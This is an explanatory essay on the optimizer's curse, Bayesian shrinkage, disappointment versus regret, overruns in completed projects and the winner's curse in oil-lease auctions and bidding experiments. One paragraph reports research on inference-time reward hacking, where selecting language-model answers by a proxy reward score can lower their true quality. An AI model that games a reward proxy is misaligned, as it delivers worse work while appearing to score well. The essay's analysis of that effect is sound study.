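# The Optimizer's Curse and Bayesian Shrinkage: When to Distrust the Highest Estimate

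## Noisy estimates and the question of whether to trust the highest one

A manager has ten proposals and money for one project. Analysts estimate what each project would be worth to the company, and the manager funds the one with the highest estimate. On average, a project chosen this way turns out to be worth less than its estimate, even when the analysts have no tendency to exaggerate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and traced it to selection, because the highest of ten uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. The effect arises wherever people rank options by an uncertain estimate and take the top one, whether they are comparing charities or versions of a web page.

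The usual remedy, which Smith and Winkler also proposed, is to shrink each estimate toward the value one would have expected before the analysis, and to shrink noisier estimates more. Some writers also conclude that one should pass over the top-scoring option for a more moderate one, but the optimizer's curse alone does not justify this.

### True values, estimates and priors

The true value of a project, μ, is its worth by the standard the manager cares about, here expected profit. It differs from the profit the company will eventually book, which also depends on luck. Smith and Winkler, in pages reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), describe μ as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. They give the example of a $50,000 consulting study of a decision whose true value might cost millions to calculate.

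The study's estimate, x, is the true value plus an error. The error spread, σ, is the standard deviation of that error, or the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Suppose σ is $4 million for each of the ten projects.

An estimate is conditionally unbiased if its average, over repeated estimation of the same option, equals the true value. If many independent teams made such estimates for one of the manager's projects, some would be too high and others too low, but their average would approach the project's true value. This property describes the estimates that would result from a fixed true value, whereas the manager, at the moment of decision, knows the estimate but not the true value. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), an introduction for general readers, pointed to the passage where Smith and Winkler make this the key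 issue.

To infer a project's true value from its estimate, the manager needs a prior, which is the distribution of true values the manager believes in before seeing the estimate. The prior has mean m and spread τ. Say the company's earlier projects of this kind were worth $10 million on average, with a spread of $4 million, and nothing distinguishes the ten proposals in advance. The posterior mean is a project's expected true value after the manager combines the prior with the estimate. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, and their spreads are equal as they are here, the posterior mean is halfway between the estimate and the prior mean. A project with an estimate of $18 million therefore has a posterior mean of $14 million. Moving an estimate toward the prior mean like this is called shrinkage.

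### From disappointment to a different choice

With these terms the argument for moderation has three steps:

1. The highest of several estimates is on average too high, even if each estimate is unbiased.
2. One should therefore shrink the estimates toward a prior.
3. One should therefore choose a less extreme option than the one with the highest estimate.

The first step is a mathematical result, and the effect can be large. In Smith and Winkler's example, ten options have the same true value and independent normal errors, and the highest estimate exceeds the truth by 1.54 standard deviations of the error on average. For the manager, that would be about $6.2 million. The gap is smaller when the true values differ. It is also an average over many such decisions, so any single project may still do better than its estimate.

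The second step is also sound, provided the prior and the error spread are about right. Smith and Winkler introduce it with an executive who is skeptical of an innovative investment that analysts recommend, even though their analysis seems fair. They call the Bayesian adjustment a "disciplined skepticism" because it lowers a high estimate by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is and how widely true values vary. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta developed a version for online experiments, where the same data are often used both to select a treatment and to measure its effect. They added a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment because Bayesian results under selection are sensitive to the choice of prior.

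But the executive could be skeptical of either the number or the recommendation. The first two steps of the argument support doubt about the number, but the third requires doubt about the recommendation, which nothing so far supports.

Suppose the manager's three highest estimates are $18 million, $16 million and $14 million. Halving each one's distance from the prior mean of $10 million turns them into $14 million, $13 million and $12 million. The manager should now expect $4 million less from the leading project, but it still ranks first. The adjustment preserves the order of all ten projects, so choosing one with a lower estimate would give up expected value. Smith and Winkler's rule is to choose the option with the highest posterior mean, which here is also the project with the highest original estimate.

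A simulation in the blogger titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* has the same structure. It models thirty charities whose true effects have a mean of zero and a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates have a spread of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top-ranked charity's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8, the right amount of shrinkage for those spreads, removed the tendency to overestimate but did not change the ranking. The top-ranked charity was actually the best in only a narrow majority of runs, but titotal advised that "you should still pick the top charity", since no other charity was more likely to be the best.

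Commenters under Muehlhauser's introduction raised the same point. One asked for a case where the correction changes the decision, and another replied with an example involving ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with an estimate of its contents and how noisy that estimate is. One box is marked 50, with no error. The estimates on the other nine can be off by as much as 19 coins in either direction, and the highest is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so a player who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than one who takes the box marked 50. Unlike in the manager's case, the estimates are not equally noisy. Noisy estimates should be shrunk more than precise ones, so the highest estimate, if noisy, can fall below a precise runner-up.

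An option whose value the manager already knows can have the same effect. If each project costs $15 million, the $18 million estimate justifies going ahead, but the $14 million posterior mean does not. Shrinkage keeps the ten projects in the same order but changes the decision, because keeping the money is an eleventh option with no estimation error to correct. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a common business version, the "champion-challenger" experiment, in which a firm tests new variants against an established default. The firm needs an accurate estimate of the winner's improvement to judge whether switching is worth the cost.

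Equal noise does not always preserve the order either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, gives an example in which true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and every estimate is off by exactly 10, upward or downward with even odds. If the true values center on zero, an estimate of 9 almost certainly belongs to an option worth −1, and an estimate of −9 to an option worth 1, so the option with the lower estimate is almost certainly better. Such errors are artificial, but they show that the order is preserved in the manager's case because all the projects are assumed to share one prior and to have normal errors with the same spread.

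### Believing an estimate and acting on it

How much to believe an estimate and which option to pick are separate questions, and mistakes about them have different consequences. In one of titotal's examples, intervention A would save 350 lives and intervention B would save 400. An evaluator overestimates A by 100 and B by 10, so A appears better, at 450 lives to 410. The evaluator funds A and saves 100 fewer lives than expected, a shortfall called the disappointment. The regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one, which here is only 50 lives.

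More accurate beliefs would reduce the disappointment in this example, but reducing the regret would require a different choice. Berman and colleagues make the general point that regret depends on which option one selects, not on its estimated value. Some common methods of correcting the winner's estimate, such as those that estimate the bias by repeatedly resampling the data, therefore don't change the regret. They correct the number used for forecasting and budgeting, but the selection is still based on the original estimates.

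A correction can even make the choice worse. One way to remove the bias is to pick the winner with half the data and measure it with the other half, but then the choice rests on only half the evidence. Suppose two versions of a web page have true averages that differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of individual responses, and fifty people are assigned to each. By Berman and colleagues' formula, the chance of picking the worse version is about 16 percent with all the data and about 24 percent with half of it. Based on their simulations, they recommend the uncorrected comparison for minimizing regret whenever the options differ at all. For an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, they recommend a variant of data-splitting, except when the true difference is large.

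The size of the disappointment is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the choice. When ten options have identical true values, the disappointment is at its worst, but the regret is zero because no other pick would have been better. When the true values differ, picking the highest estimate can lead to disappointment and still be a good choice. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, consider three options whose true values are one error spread apart. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 error spreads on average, but it is the best of the three 73 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random pick. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse*, explains the distinction with a decision tree. Choosing the branch with the higher estimated payoff at each fork may be the best one can do with the information available,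 but it is a mistake to average those same estimates to calculate what the whole tree is worth.

*Embedded Agency* explains why. A Bayesian estimate removes the predictable disappointment, but it uses only the information in the original measurement and the prior. It leads to a better choice when that information changes the ranking of the options, as the noise labels on the boxes did. When every option has the same prior and the same normal error distribution, the Bayesian estimates rank the options in the same order as the raw ones.

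### Whether to optimize less hard

Even after correcting the estimates and re-ranking the options, a person might choose at random among the top few or divide the money between them instead of taking the highest. Gavin and Jan argue for something close to this in charitable giving in *we can do better than argmax*. "Argmax" is their label for putting all resources on the top-ranked option, and they would instead give every option a share according to its estimated value. One of their reasons is the optimizer's curse. They write that it inflates the estimate of the top option and that this inflation will often scramble the top few ranks, so spreading resources ensures that the truly best option gets something.

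It does ensure that, but a ranking that may be wrong can still be the best guide available. If the manager could divide the money among projects, and returns within each project were constant, every dollar moved from the first-ranked project to the second would go from a project with a posterior mean of $14 million to one with a posterior mean of $13 million. Gavin and Jan have other, stronger reasons, which would apply even if every estimate were exact. Returns diminish as more money goes to one cause, and a community that funds only its current favorite never learns about the alternatives.

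Some research on language models also recommends restraint in response to the curse. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate several, score each with a reward model (a second model trained to predict how good an answer is) and keep the one with the highest score. The score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the answer's true quality. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure as subject to the winner's curse, the related effect in auctions. They find that as the number of candidates grows, the true quality of the selected answer can rise to a peak and then fall. They propose "hedging", which means tuning how strongly the score influences selection to keep true quality near its peak.

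Overestimation alone cannot produce that fall in true quality. If the manager looked at twenty projects instead of ten, with the same prior and the same normal errors, the leading estimate would be further from the truth on average, but the leading project would also be worth more on average. For true quality to decline, higher scores must at some point indicate worse answers, and whether they do depends on how the errors behave at the top of the scale. Steady improvement is one of the four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues derive, along with the rise and fall.

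If the manager's posterior means are right, the project with the highest one is the best bet, and choosing at random among the top few can only lower the expected value. Any argument against picking the top project must therefore rest on doubt about the posterior means, because the prior or the assumed errors may be wrong in a way that matters most for extreme options. *Embedded Agency* presents quantilization as a response to that doubt. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of options, say the best 1 percent, drawn from a distribution that the designer trusts to contain few bad errors. The designer doesn't have to estimate the error in any particular option but does need a trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where to get one.

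## The optimizer's curse and postdecision surprise

Economists had described the optimizer's curse decades before Smith and Winkler gave it that name. In 1974 K. C. Brown published a note in the *Journal of Finance* on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects. According to Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, Brown observed that the estimates for adopted projects will look too optimistic because firms do not adopt projects with low estimates. Even if a firm overrates and underrates projects equally often, it adopts more of the ones it overrates, and it sees results only for the projects it adopts.

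*The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* extends this reasoning to the cost overruns of first-of-a-kind projects. Firms use cost estimates to decide what to build, so they tend to build projects whose costs they have underestimated, even if their estimation method is unbiased. The average overrun is larger when costs are more uncertain.

The term "postdecision surprise" comes from Harrison and March (1984), *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. It means the value an option delivers minus its estimated value. Decision makers feel some elation when the surprise is positive and disappointment when it is negative. Smith and Winkler put the term in the subtitle of *The optimizer's curse* and used it to connect their theory with what a decision maker can observe. A company can observe what a project earned but not its true value, μ. Over many decisions the luck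 in those earnings averages out, so the average surprise approaches the average of μ − x, where x is the estimate. If that average is negative, the company can expect to be disappointed on average.

### The proof

Suppose the manager can fund only one of two projects. The first is truly worth $12 million but has an estimate of $17 million. The second is truly worth $14 million and has an estimate of $15 million. The manager funds the first and is disappointed when it turns out to be worth $5 million less than estimated.

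The proof, which Ben-Haim sets out in the lecture notes, compares the chosen option with the best one, meaning the one with the highest true value. It uses two facts:

- The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, since otherwise the manager would have chosen the best option.
- The chosen option's true value is at most the best option's true value.

Together they give a chain of two inequalities:

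x(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ x(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ x(best) − μ(best)

The first inequality holds because μ(best) is at least as large as μ(chosen), so subtracting μ(best) leaves no more than subtracting μ(chosen). The second holds because x(best) is no larger than x(chosen). For the manager's two projects, the three terms are $5 million, $3 million and $1 million.

If many teams each make their own estimates of the same projects, the chosen project may vary from team to team, but the best project stays the same because the true values are fixed. The best project's estimate is conditionally unbiased, so the last term in the chain averages zero. The first term, the disappointment, is at least as large as the last term for every team, so its average cannot be negative. The average is strictly positive if there is any chance that another project's estimate will exceed the best project's.

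This argument works for any number of options and any true values. The errors need not be normal, independent or equally large, and only the estimate for the truly best option must be unbiased. If analysts overrate or underrate some of the other options, the average disappointment still cannot be negative, but it can be if they also underrate the best option, as very cautious analysts might.

A similar result holds when a government approves many projects instead of one. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, model a decision maker who is more likely to approve projects with higher forecast payoffs but also responds to other considerations. They argue that if forecasts are right on average across all candidates and have any influence on approval, the approved projects will fall short of their forecasts on average. The first condition is slightly too weak.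 Estimates already shrunk toward an accurate prior meet it, but projects selected on those estimates do not disappoint on average. The argument is sound if each project's forecast is unbiased given its true payoff. Among projects with the same true payoff, approval then favors those with higher forecasts, which pushes the average forecast of the approved projects above their average true payoff.

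### How large the disappointment is

The proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on the distribution of the errors. In the simplest case, all options have the same true value, and their errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation, σ. With two such options, the higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the difference between them. The average is unbiased, so the expected disappointment comes entirely from the half-difference, which averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

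For larger sets, Ben-Haim uses the fact that the highest estimate falls below a given level only if all the estimates do. Each estimate has an even chance of falling below the common true value, so all of them do so one time in eight with three options and about one time in a thousand with ten. The highest of ten is therefore almost certain to be an overestimate. In Smith and Winkler's table, the average disappointment is 0.85 error spreads with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Each added option adds less to the average disappointment than the one before it. The second adds 0.56 error spreads and the tenth adds 0.06.

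These figures assume that the errors in the estimates are independent, but estimates often depend on a shared input. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all of which depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two options of equal true value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, say $4 million.

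- If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four. The higher estimate is then $4 million too high, and in the remaining quarter of cases it is $4 million too low. The average disappointment is $2 million.
- If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time. The average disappointment is zero.
- If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is too high every time, and the manager always picks it. The average disappointment is the full $4 million.

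For normal errors, the effect of correlation is more gradual. With a correlation of 0.5 between two equally good options, the average disappointment falls from 0.56 to 0.40 standard deviations of the error. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it does not affect which plan wins, and picking the highest estimate does not bias it upward. Shared errors do not make any single estimate more accurate, however. A manager who overstates the oil in the ground can still be badly wrong about whichever plan wins.

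### Disappointment and regret

Equally good options produce disappointment but no regret. Berman and colleagues show how the two quantities are related when the options differ. They distinguish two forms of the winner's curse, and both correspond to terms in the proof. The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value, which is the disappointment. The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. The difference between them is the regret:

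selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

For the manager's two projects, this is $5 million minus $3 million, or $2 million. The manager loses that amount by funding a project worth $12 million when one worth $14 million was available.

The distinction also helps explain an error in Smith and Winkler's original paper. Its figures for the average disappointment for three options with evenly spaced true values were too low. At a separation of 1.0, for example, the paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 error spreads instead of 0.54. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the problem, Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007, attributing it to a mistake in their simulation. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reprint the uncorrected page.

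The wrong figures appear to measure the global winner's curse instead of the selective one. A direct calculation with normal errors gives a global curse of 0.22 at a separation of 1.0 and 0.05 at a separation of 2.0, matching the original paper. Subtracting the published figures from the corrected ones therefore gives the average regret, which neither document lists. All amounts in the table are in error spreads.

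| Separation between neighboring true values | Disappointment (corrected) | Global winner's curse (published as disappointment) | Regret | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 92% |

As the options move apart, disappointment falls steadily, but regret rises and then falls. A manager who looked only at disappointment would think decisions were better at a separation of 1.0 than at zero, even though the average loss from choosing the wrong option rises from zero to almost a third of an error spread.

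For two options, Berman and colleagues give a formula for the average regret. With equally noisy estimates it reduces to

Δ × Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Δ is the gap between the true values and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in parentheses. The second factor is the chance of choosing the worse option, and Δ is the cost of doing so. A wider gap makes the mistake more expensive but less likely. The product is largest when the gap is about one error spread, and even then it is only 0.24 error spreads. With the manager's error spread of $4 million, choosing the higher of two estimates costs at most about $1 million on average compared with perfect knowledge. The average disappointment can reach $2.3 million, which happens when the two projects are equally good.

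### Which correction to use

The two forms of the curse differ by the regret, so no single correction can remove both when there is a risk of choosing the wrong option. In the two-project example, the manager would have to subtract $5 million from the winning estimate to predict the value of the chosen project, but only $3 million to predict the value of the best one.

Berman and colleagues tested corrections in simulated experiments with two versions of a treatment and 20 to 100 participants. To predict the selected version's performance, they recommend cross-fitting, a variant of data-splitting in which the analyst swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the results. To estimate the value of the best version, they recommend a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by resampling, when the true difference between the versions is small or moderate. When that difference reaches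 0.8 standard deviations of individual responses, they recommend the uncorrected average for both purposes, because selection then seldom picks the worse version and little bias remains.

These recommendations concern average bias, but removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. A company testing a new web page against its current one could correct the winner's estimate so heavily that it can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile. For keeping the typical squared error small, Berman and colleagues often prefer Bayesian shrinkage or no correction.

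Cross-fitting can work in such experiments because the company observes real responses to every version. In many other problems, nobody has observed what would happen under the recommended decision, so analysts predict it with a model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers in which researchers estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. In 53 of these, the researchers calculated the improvement from a model of the same kind as the one they had optimized, and in 35 from the same model.

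Bastani and colleagues tested how misleading this can be by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still estimated employment gains of about 60 percent. Splitting the data does not reliably solve the problem, because two models fitted to separate halves can be biased in the same direction. Published studies of refugee assignment report gains of 22 to 75 percent. The simulation does not prove those gains false, but it shows that the method could have produced figures of that size without any real benefit. One of the teams behind these studies has begun to re-estimate its gains without relying on a model of outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues describe its preliminary results as promising.

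### Evidence from completed projects

Organizations that keep both their forecasts and their results can check whether the projects they chose fell short of expectations. Pohl and Mihaljek, in *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice*, compared two estimates of the economic return on 1,015 World Bank projects. Bank staff made the first when they appraised the project and the second when construction ended, usually five to ten years later. The average estimate fell from 22 to 16 percent, and projects with higher initial estimates tended to fall further. On the line that Pohl and Mihaljek fitted to the data, an initial estimate of 10 percent stayed at about 10 percent at completion, but one of 30 percent dropped to 19 percent. The highest initial estimate, 158 percent for a seed project in India, fell to 11 percent.

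Noisy estimates would produce the pattern at the top, since very high estimates are the most likely to contain large positive errors. But noise alone does not explain the lower average. If the Bank had financed every candidate and its estimates had been unbiased, underestimated projects would have offset the overestimated ones. In fact, with few exceptions, the Bank financed only projects with an estimated return of at least 10 percent. Its appraisers may also have been too optimistic, and the projects shared some bad luck. In one of Pohl and Mihaljek's regressions, the average amount of unexpected inflation lowered returns by 4.6 percentage points, which is most of the drop.

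Evidence from private companies is patchier. In *Fifty years of Research on Accuracy of Capital Expenditure Project Estimates*, Linder (2005) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that overoptimism was a real but not universal problem. In one study, three American industrial companies achieved 99, 77 and 96 percent of their planned profitability. In another, three-quarters of 38 Finnish companies said their results were typically better than forecast. Linder also found serious weaknesses in the research, including small samples and reliance on managers' accounts of their own forecasts.

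One study in Linder's review divided 50 projects at a single company by type. Projects to expand production achieved 60 percent of their forecast value and new products only 10 percent, while cost-cutting projects exceeded their forecasts by 10 percent. This fits the prediction that disappointment grows with uncertainty, because a company can estimate the savings from a familiar process more accurately than the sales of a new product. But new products may also attract more enthusiasm, so biased forecasts could also explain the figures.

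Managers who compare forecasts with results only for adopted projects would see overestimates even if the forecasters were honest and competent, so managers' own explanations for overestimates do not establish the cause. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at large American companies in which 80 percent thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of those, 37 percent blamed intentional exaggeration and 36 percent blamed inexperience. Rasmusen points out that a boss can learn from experience to discount proposals by about the right amount while misunderstanding the reason, for example by supposing that staff become attached to the projects they research.

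The dispute has been sharpest over roads and railways. Bent Flyvbjerg, the best-known researcher on overruns in large projects, has argued that honest errors would scatter more evenly around zero, so the persistent underestimation of costs must reflect deception or psychological bias. Eliasson and Fosgerau disagree. They took the listed costs and benefits of 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan, treated these as the true values, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a spread of 30 percent, the selected projects cost about 15 percent more than their estimates on average, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. With a spread of 50 percent, both figures rose to around 30 percent. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection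 could produce most of that range without any dishonesty.

Whether it did so is uncertain, because Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the size of the errors in their simulation. They say there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and claim only that an average overrun does not prove it. They also found that even with large errors, the selected projects had a much higher average ratio of benefits to costs than a random selection would have had, so estimates that regularly disappoint can still be worth using.

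Later Swedish data suggest that cost overruns have other causes too. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 investments through successive versions of the national plan, beginning with the first version that included each one. Costs rose mainly during planning, by an average of 28 percent as projects moved from early to late planning, compared with about 7 percent between the decision to start construction and completion. This timing is consistent with selection, since projects enter the plan based on early, very uncertain estimates. The distribution of cost changes fits less well. Most projects changed little in cost, but a minority became vastly more expensive, and selection among estimates with symmetric errors would not by itself produce such a long tail. Eliasson puts much of the blame on the government's reluctance to drop a project once it is in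 the plan, which gives the project's supporters a reason to underestimate its cost and leaves room for its scope to grow.

Eliasson and Fosgerau propose one test that uses only completed projects. If selection is at work and each forecast equals the true payoff plus an error, the overestimate should be largest for projects that turned out poorly, because weak projects, unlike strong ones, need an overly high forecast to win approval. This pattern would show that selection contributed to the shortfall, but forecasters could also have been overoptimistic. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how the rejected projects would have turned out, or at least have independent estimates for all the candidates. If forecasts were too high across all the candidates, the forecasters were biased, but if they were too high only for the approved projects, selection would be enough to explain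 the shortfall.

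## The winner's curse in auctions and oil leases

In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company bid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico and won almost every tract it wanted. Paying for them strained its budget for a couple of years, and managers concluded that they had overbid. Ed Capen, then a geophysicist in the company's research department, recalled the next sale in *Bidding Science Saved*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine *AAPG Explorer*. Several departments lowered their figures before the sale, each unaware that the others were doing the same. Geologists cut the odds of finding oil, geophysicists reduced their estimates of the deposits' size, and the researcher Bill Campbell took off about another 30 percent. After these combined cuts, the company won no tracts.

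Capen, Campbell and their colleague Robert Clapp then tried to calculate how far a bidder should lower its bid. After a merger had turned the company into Atlantic Richfield, they published their answer in the 1971 paper that introduced the term "winner's curse". The paper began with the industry's poor returns. Since 1950, they wrote, the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union" (quoted in Thaler, 1988, *The Winner's Curse*). Their explanation was that companies' estimates of the same tract differ widely and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued and lose the ones they have undervalued. In *On Competitive Bidding*, Oren and Williams (1975) built a formal model that supported this reasoning and extended it well beyond oil.

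Capen, Clapp and Campbell compared bids to show how much companies disagreed. Among serious competitors for a tract, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77 percent of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26 percent. In *Winner's curse*, Walls studied deep-water sales in the Gulf and found that since 2010 the winning bid on contested blocks has averaged more than double the next one. Walls calls the difference an "overbid", but a company can outbid its rivals by a wide margin and still make money if the tract is good enough.

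Atlantic Richfield's strategy was to bid about 30 percent of its own estimate of a tract's value, a discount of about 70 percent. The fraction depended on the competition and on how uncertain the estimate was. According to Capen, the company used the method for more than thirty years and saved about $300 million on one sale.

### Valuing the prize as the winner

The argument applies to common-value auctions, which *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) defines as those in which the item is worth the same to every bidder, but no bidder knows that value when bidding. Oil tracts are the standard example because the amount of oil in the ground does not depend on who drills for it. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and these values can differ between bidders. Many auctions have elements of both. For example, someone bidding on a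 painting may want to enjoy it and also to resell it one day.

Suppose ten companies bid for a tract that is worth $20 million to each of them. Each company's estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $4 million. The highest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so it averages about $26.2 million. If every company bids $4 million less than its estimate, the winner pays about $22.2 million on average and loses about $2.2 million. With only three companies, the highest estimate is on average about $3.4 million too high, and the same bidding rule gives the winner an average profit of about $0.6 million.

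Subtracting a fixed amount fails because it ignores what a company learns by winning. A rational bidder estimates the tract's value on the assumption that its bid is the highest. When all the companies follow the same bidding rule, winning means that every rival had a lower signal. If the companies know nothing about the tract except their signals, each should therefore reduce its signal by the average error of the highest signal, which is $6.2 million when there are ten bidders.

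A company that bid this corrected value would only break even on average, so it has to bid lower still to make a profit. With many rivals, a company that leaves itself a large profit margin will probably lose the tract to one that accepts a smaller margin. More rivals therefore lower a company's bid by increasing the correction for winning, but also raise it by reducing the margin the company can afford to add.

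If the errors are normally distributed, one can calculate where these effects balance. The table shows how far below its signal each company should bid (called shading) if all the others shade by the same amount. These figures are for a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays its own bid and the error spread is $4 million.

| Number of bidders | Correction for winning | Profit margin | Total shading |
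|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.3 million | $4.8 million | $7.1 million |
| 3 | $3.4 million | $2.6 million | $6.0 million |
| 4 | $4.1 million | $1.9 million | $6.0 million |
| 10 | $6.2 million | $0.9 million | $7.1 million |
| 20 | $7.5 million | $0.6 million | $8.1 million |

When a third company joins the first two, competition has a larger effect than the correction for the winner's curse, so everyone should bid closer to their signals. Beyond four bidders, the correction outweighs competition and everyone should shade more. Kagel gives similar advice in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, saying that a company should shade its bid a little more once an oil auction has more than two or three bidders. The seller still gains from each additional bidder because the average winning bid equals the true value minus the profit margin, which keeps shrinking.

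A company can bid far below its estimate of a tract's value without correcting for the winner's curse. Walls describes a traditional method that multiplies the profit from winning (the estimated value minus the bid) by the probability that the bid wins, then picks the bid with the highest result. For one Gulf block with an assumed value of $30 million, the best bid was only $4.2 million because past winning bids on similar blocks were low. But the method uses the same $30 million whether the company wins or loses, so it doesn't adjust the estimate for what the company would learn by winning.

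### One signal or all the estimates

By contrast, the manager choosing among ten projects learns nothing more about the leading project's value from the fact that its estimate is the highest, provided the prior is correct and the projects are independent. That project has an estimate of $18 million and, after shrinkage, a posterior mean of $14 million. The shrinkage already allows for the likelihood that a high estimate contains a positive error, and the nine lower estimates do not change the posterior mean because they concern other projects.

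Now suppose a company has the same prior about a single tract, and its signal is also $18 million. Before the auction, its posterior mean is also $14 million. Winning against one rival with an equally noisy signal lowers the tract's expected value to about $13.4 million, and winning against nine such rivals lowers it to about $11.5 million. The company has not seen its rivals' signals about the tract, so winning is new evidence that they were all lower. The expected value falls further with nine rivals because nine lower signals are stronger evidence than one.

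A company that could see every bidder's signal would not need this correction. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, point out that when all bidders have equally good information, the best guide to the item's value is a simple average of their independent, unbiased estimates. Once a bidder has that average, it makes no difference whose estimate was highest. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, apply the same logic to companies that agree to bid together. A group that pools all its members' signals before deciding whether to buy faces no winner's curse.

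A lower estimate also affects the decision differently in an auction. When the manager's estimate of the leading project falls from $18 million to $14 million, the project costs the same and still ranks first, so the manager still picks it. In an auction, the estimate determines the price the company offers. Capen, Clapp and Campbell warned that anyone who bids what they think a tract is worth will eventually "be taken for a cleaning." A company that would have paid up to $14 million for the tract should pay no more than $11.5 million if it expects nine rivals. It may lose the tract as a result, but paying more would lose money on average.

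### Experiments with coins and companies

Bazerman and Samuelson ran the first experiment on the winner's curse, with 419 MBA students in twelve classes at Boston University. Each class took part in four sealed-bid auctions for jars of coins or paper clips, with a cash value assigned to each clip. Every jar was worth $8, which the students did not know, and the winner would receive the jar's value minus the bid. The students also estimated each jar's value, with a $2 prize for the closest guess.

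The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the winning bid averaged $10.01, for an average loss of $2.01. Bazerman and Samuelson told the students how many people they were bidding against, and varied the group size from 4 to 26. Individual students did not bid significantly less in larger groups, so the average winning bid rose by about 18 cents for each additional bidder. But a few extremely high bids affected these averages, and the students received no feedback between auctions, so they couldn't learn from their losses.

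Kagel, Dan Levin and their colleagues gave bidders that chance. In their experiments, the true value of an item varied at random within a known range. Each bidder saw a signal that could be too high or too low by up to a fixed amount that the bidders knew, so a bidder could rule out a loss by bidding that much less than the signal. The bidders started with some cash, typically about $10, and had to stop if they lost it all. After each auction, they saw everyone's bids and signals and the true value.

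Over the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction, whereas the theory of rational bidding predicted a profit of $1.90. About 41 percent went bankrupt. Of the winning bids, 82 percent exceeded the item's expected value given that the bidder had the highest signal, so bad luck does not explain the losses.

People who had already taken part in such an experiment did better, but only in small groups. With three or four bidders they made an average profit of $4.32, compared with a predicted $7.48. With six or seven bidders they lost 54 cents on average, when rational bidding would have earned $4.82. They bid more aggressively in the larger groups, although in this design they should have bid more cautiously. Kagel concludes that they had learned how to bid in a particular setting without learning the principle behind it.

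Professional experience did not help much either. Thaler describes an experiment in which Kagel, Levin and Douglas Dyer found that managers from construction firms, who regularly compete for contracts, did no better than students. The lowest bid won, as in construction, so the curse fell on whoever most underestimated the cost. Dyer, Kagel and Levin suggested that the managers relied on rules of thumb that protected them on real projects but did not carry over to an unfamiliar task.

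People also fail to condition on success when they have no competitors. In another of Samuelson and Bazerman's experiments, participants made an offer for a company whose value to its present owner was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The owner knew the value and would accept any offer at least that high. Under the buyer's management the company would be worth 50 percent more.

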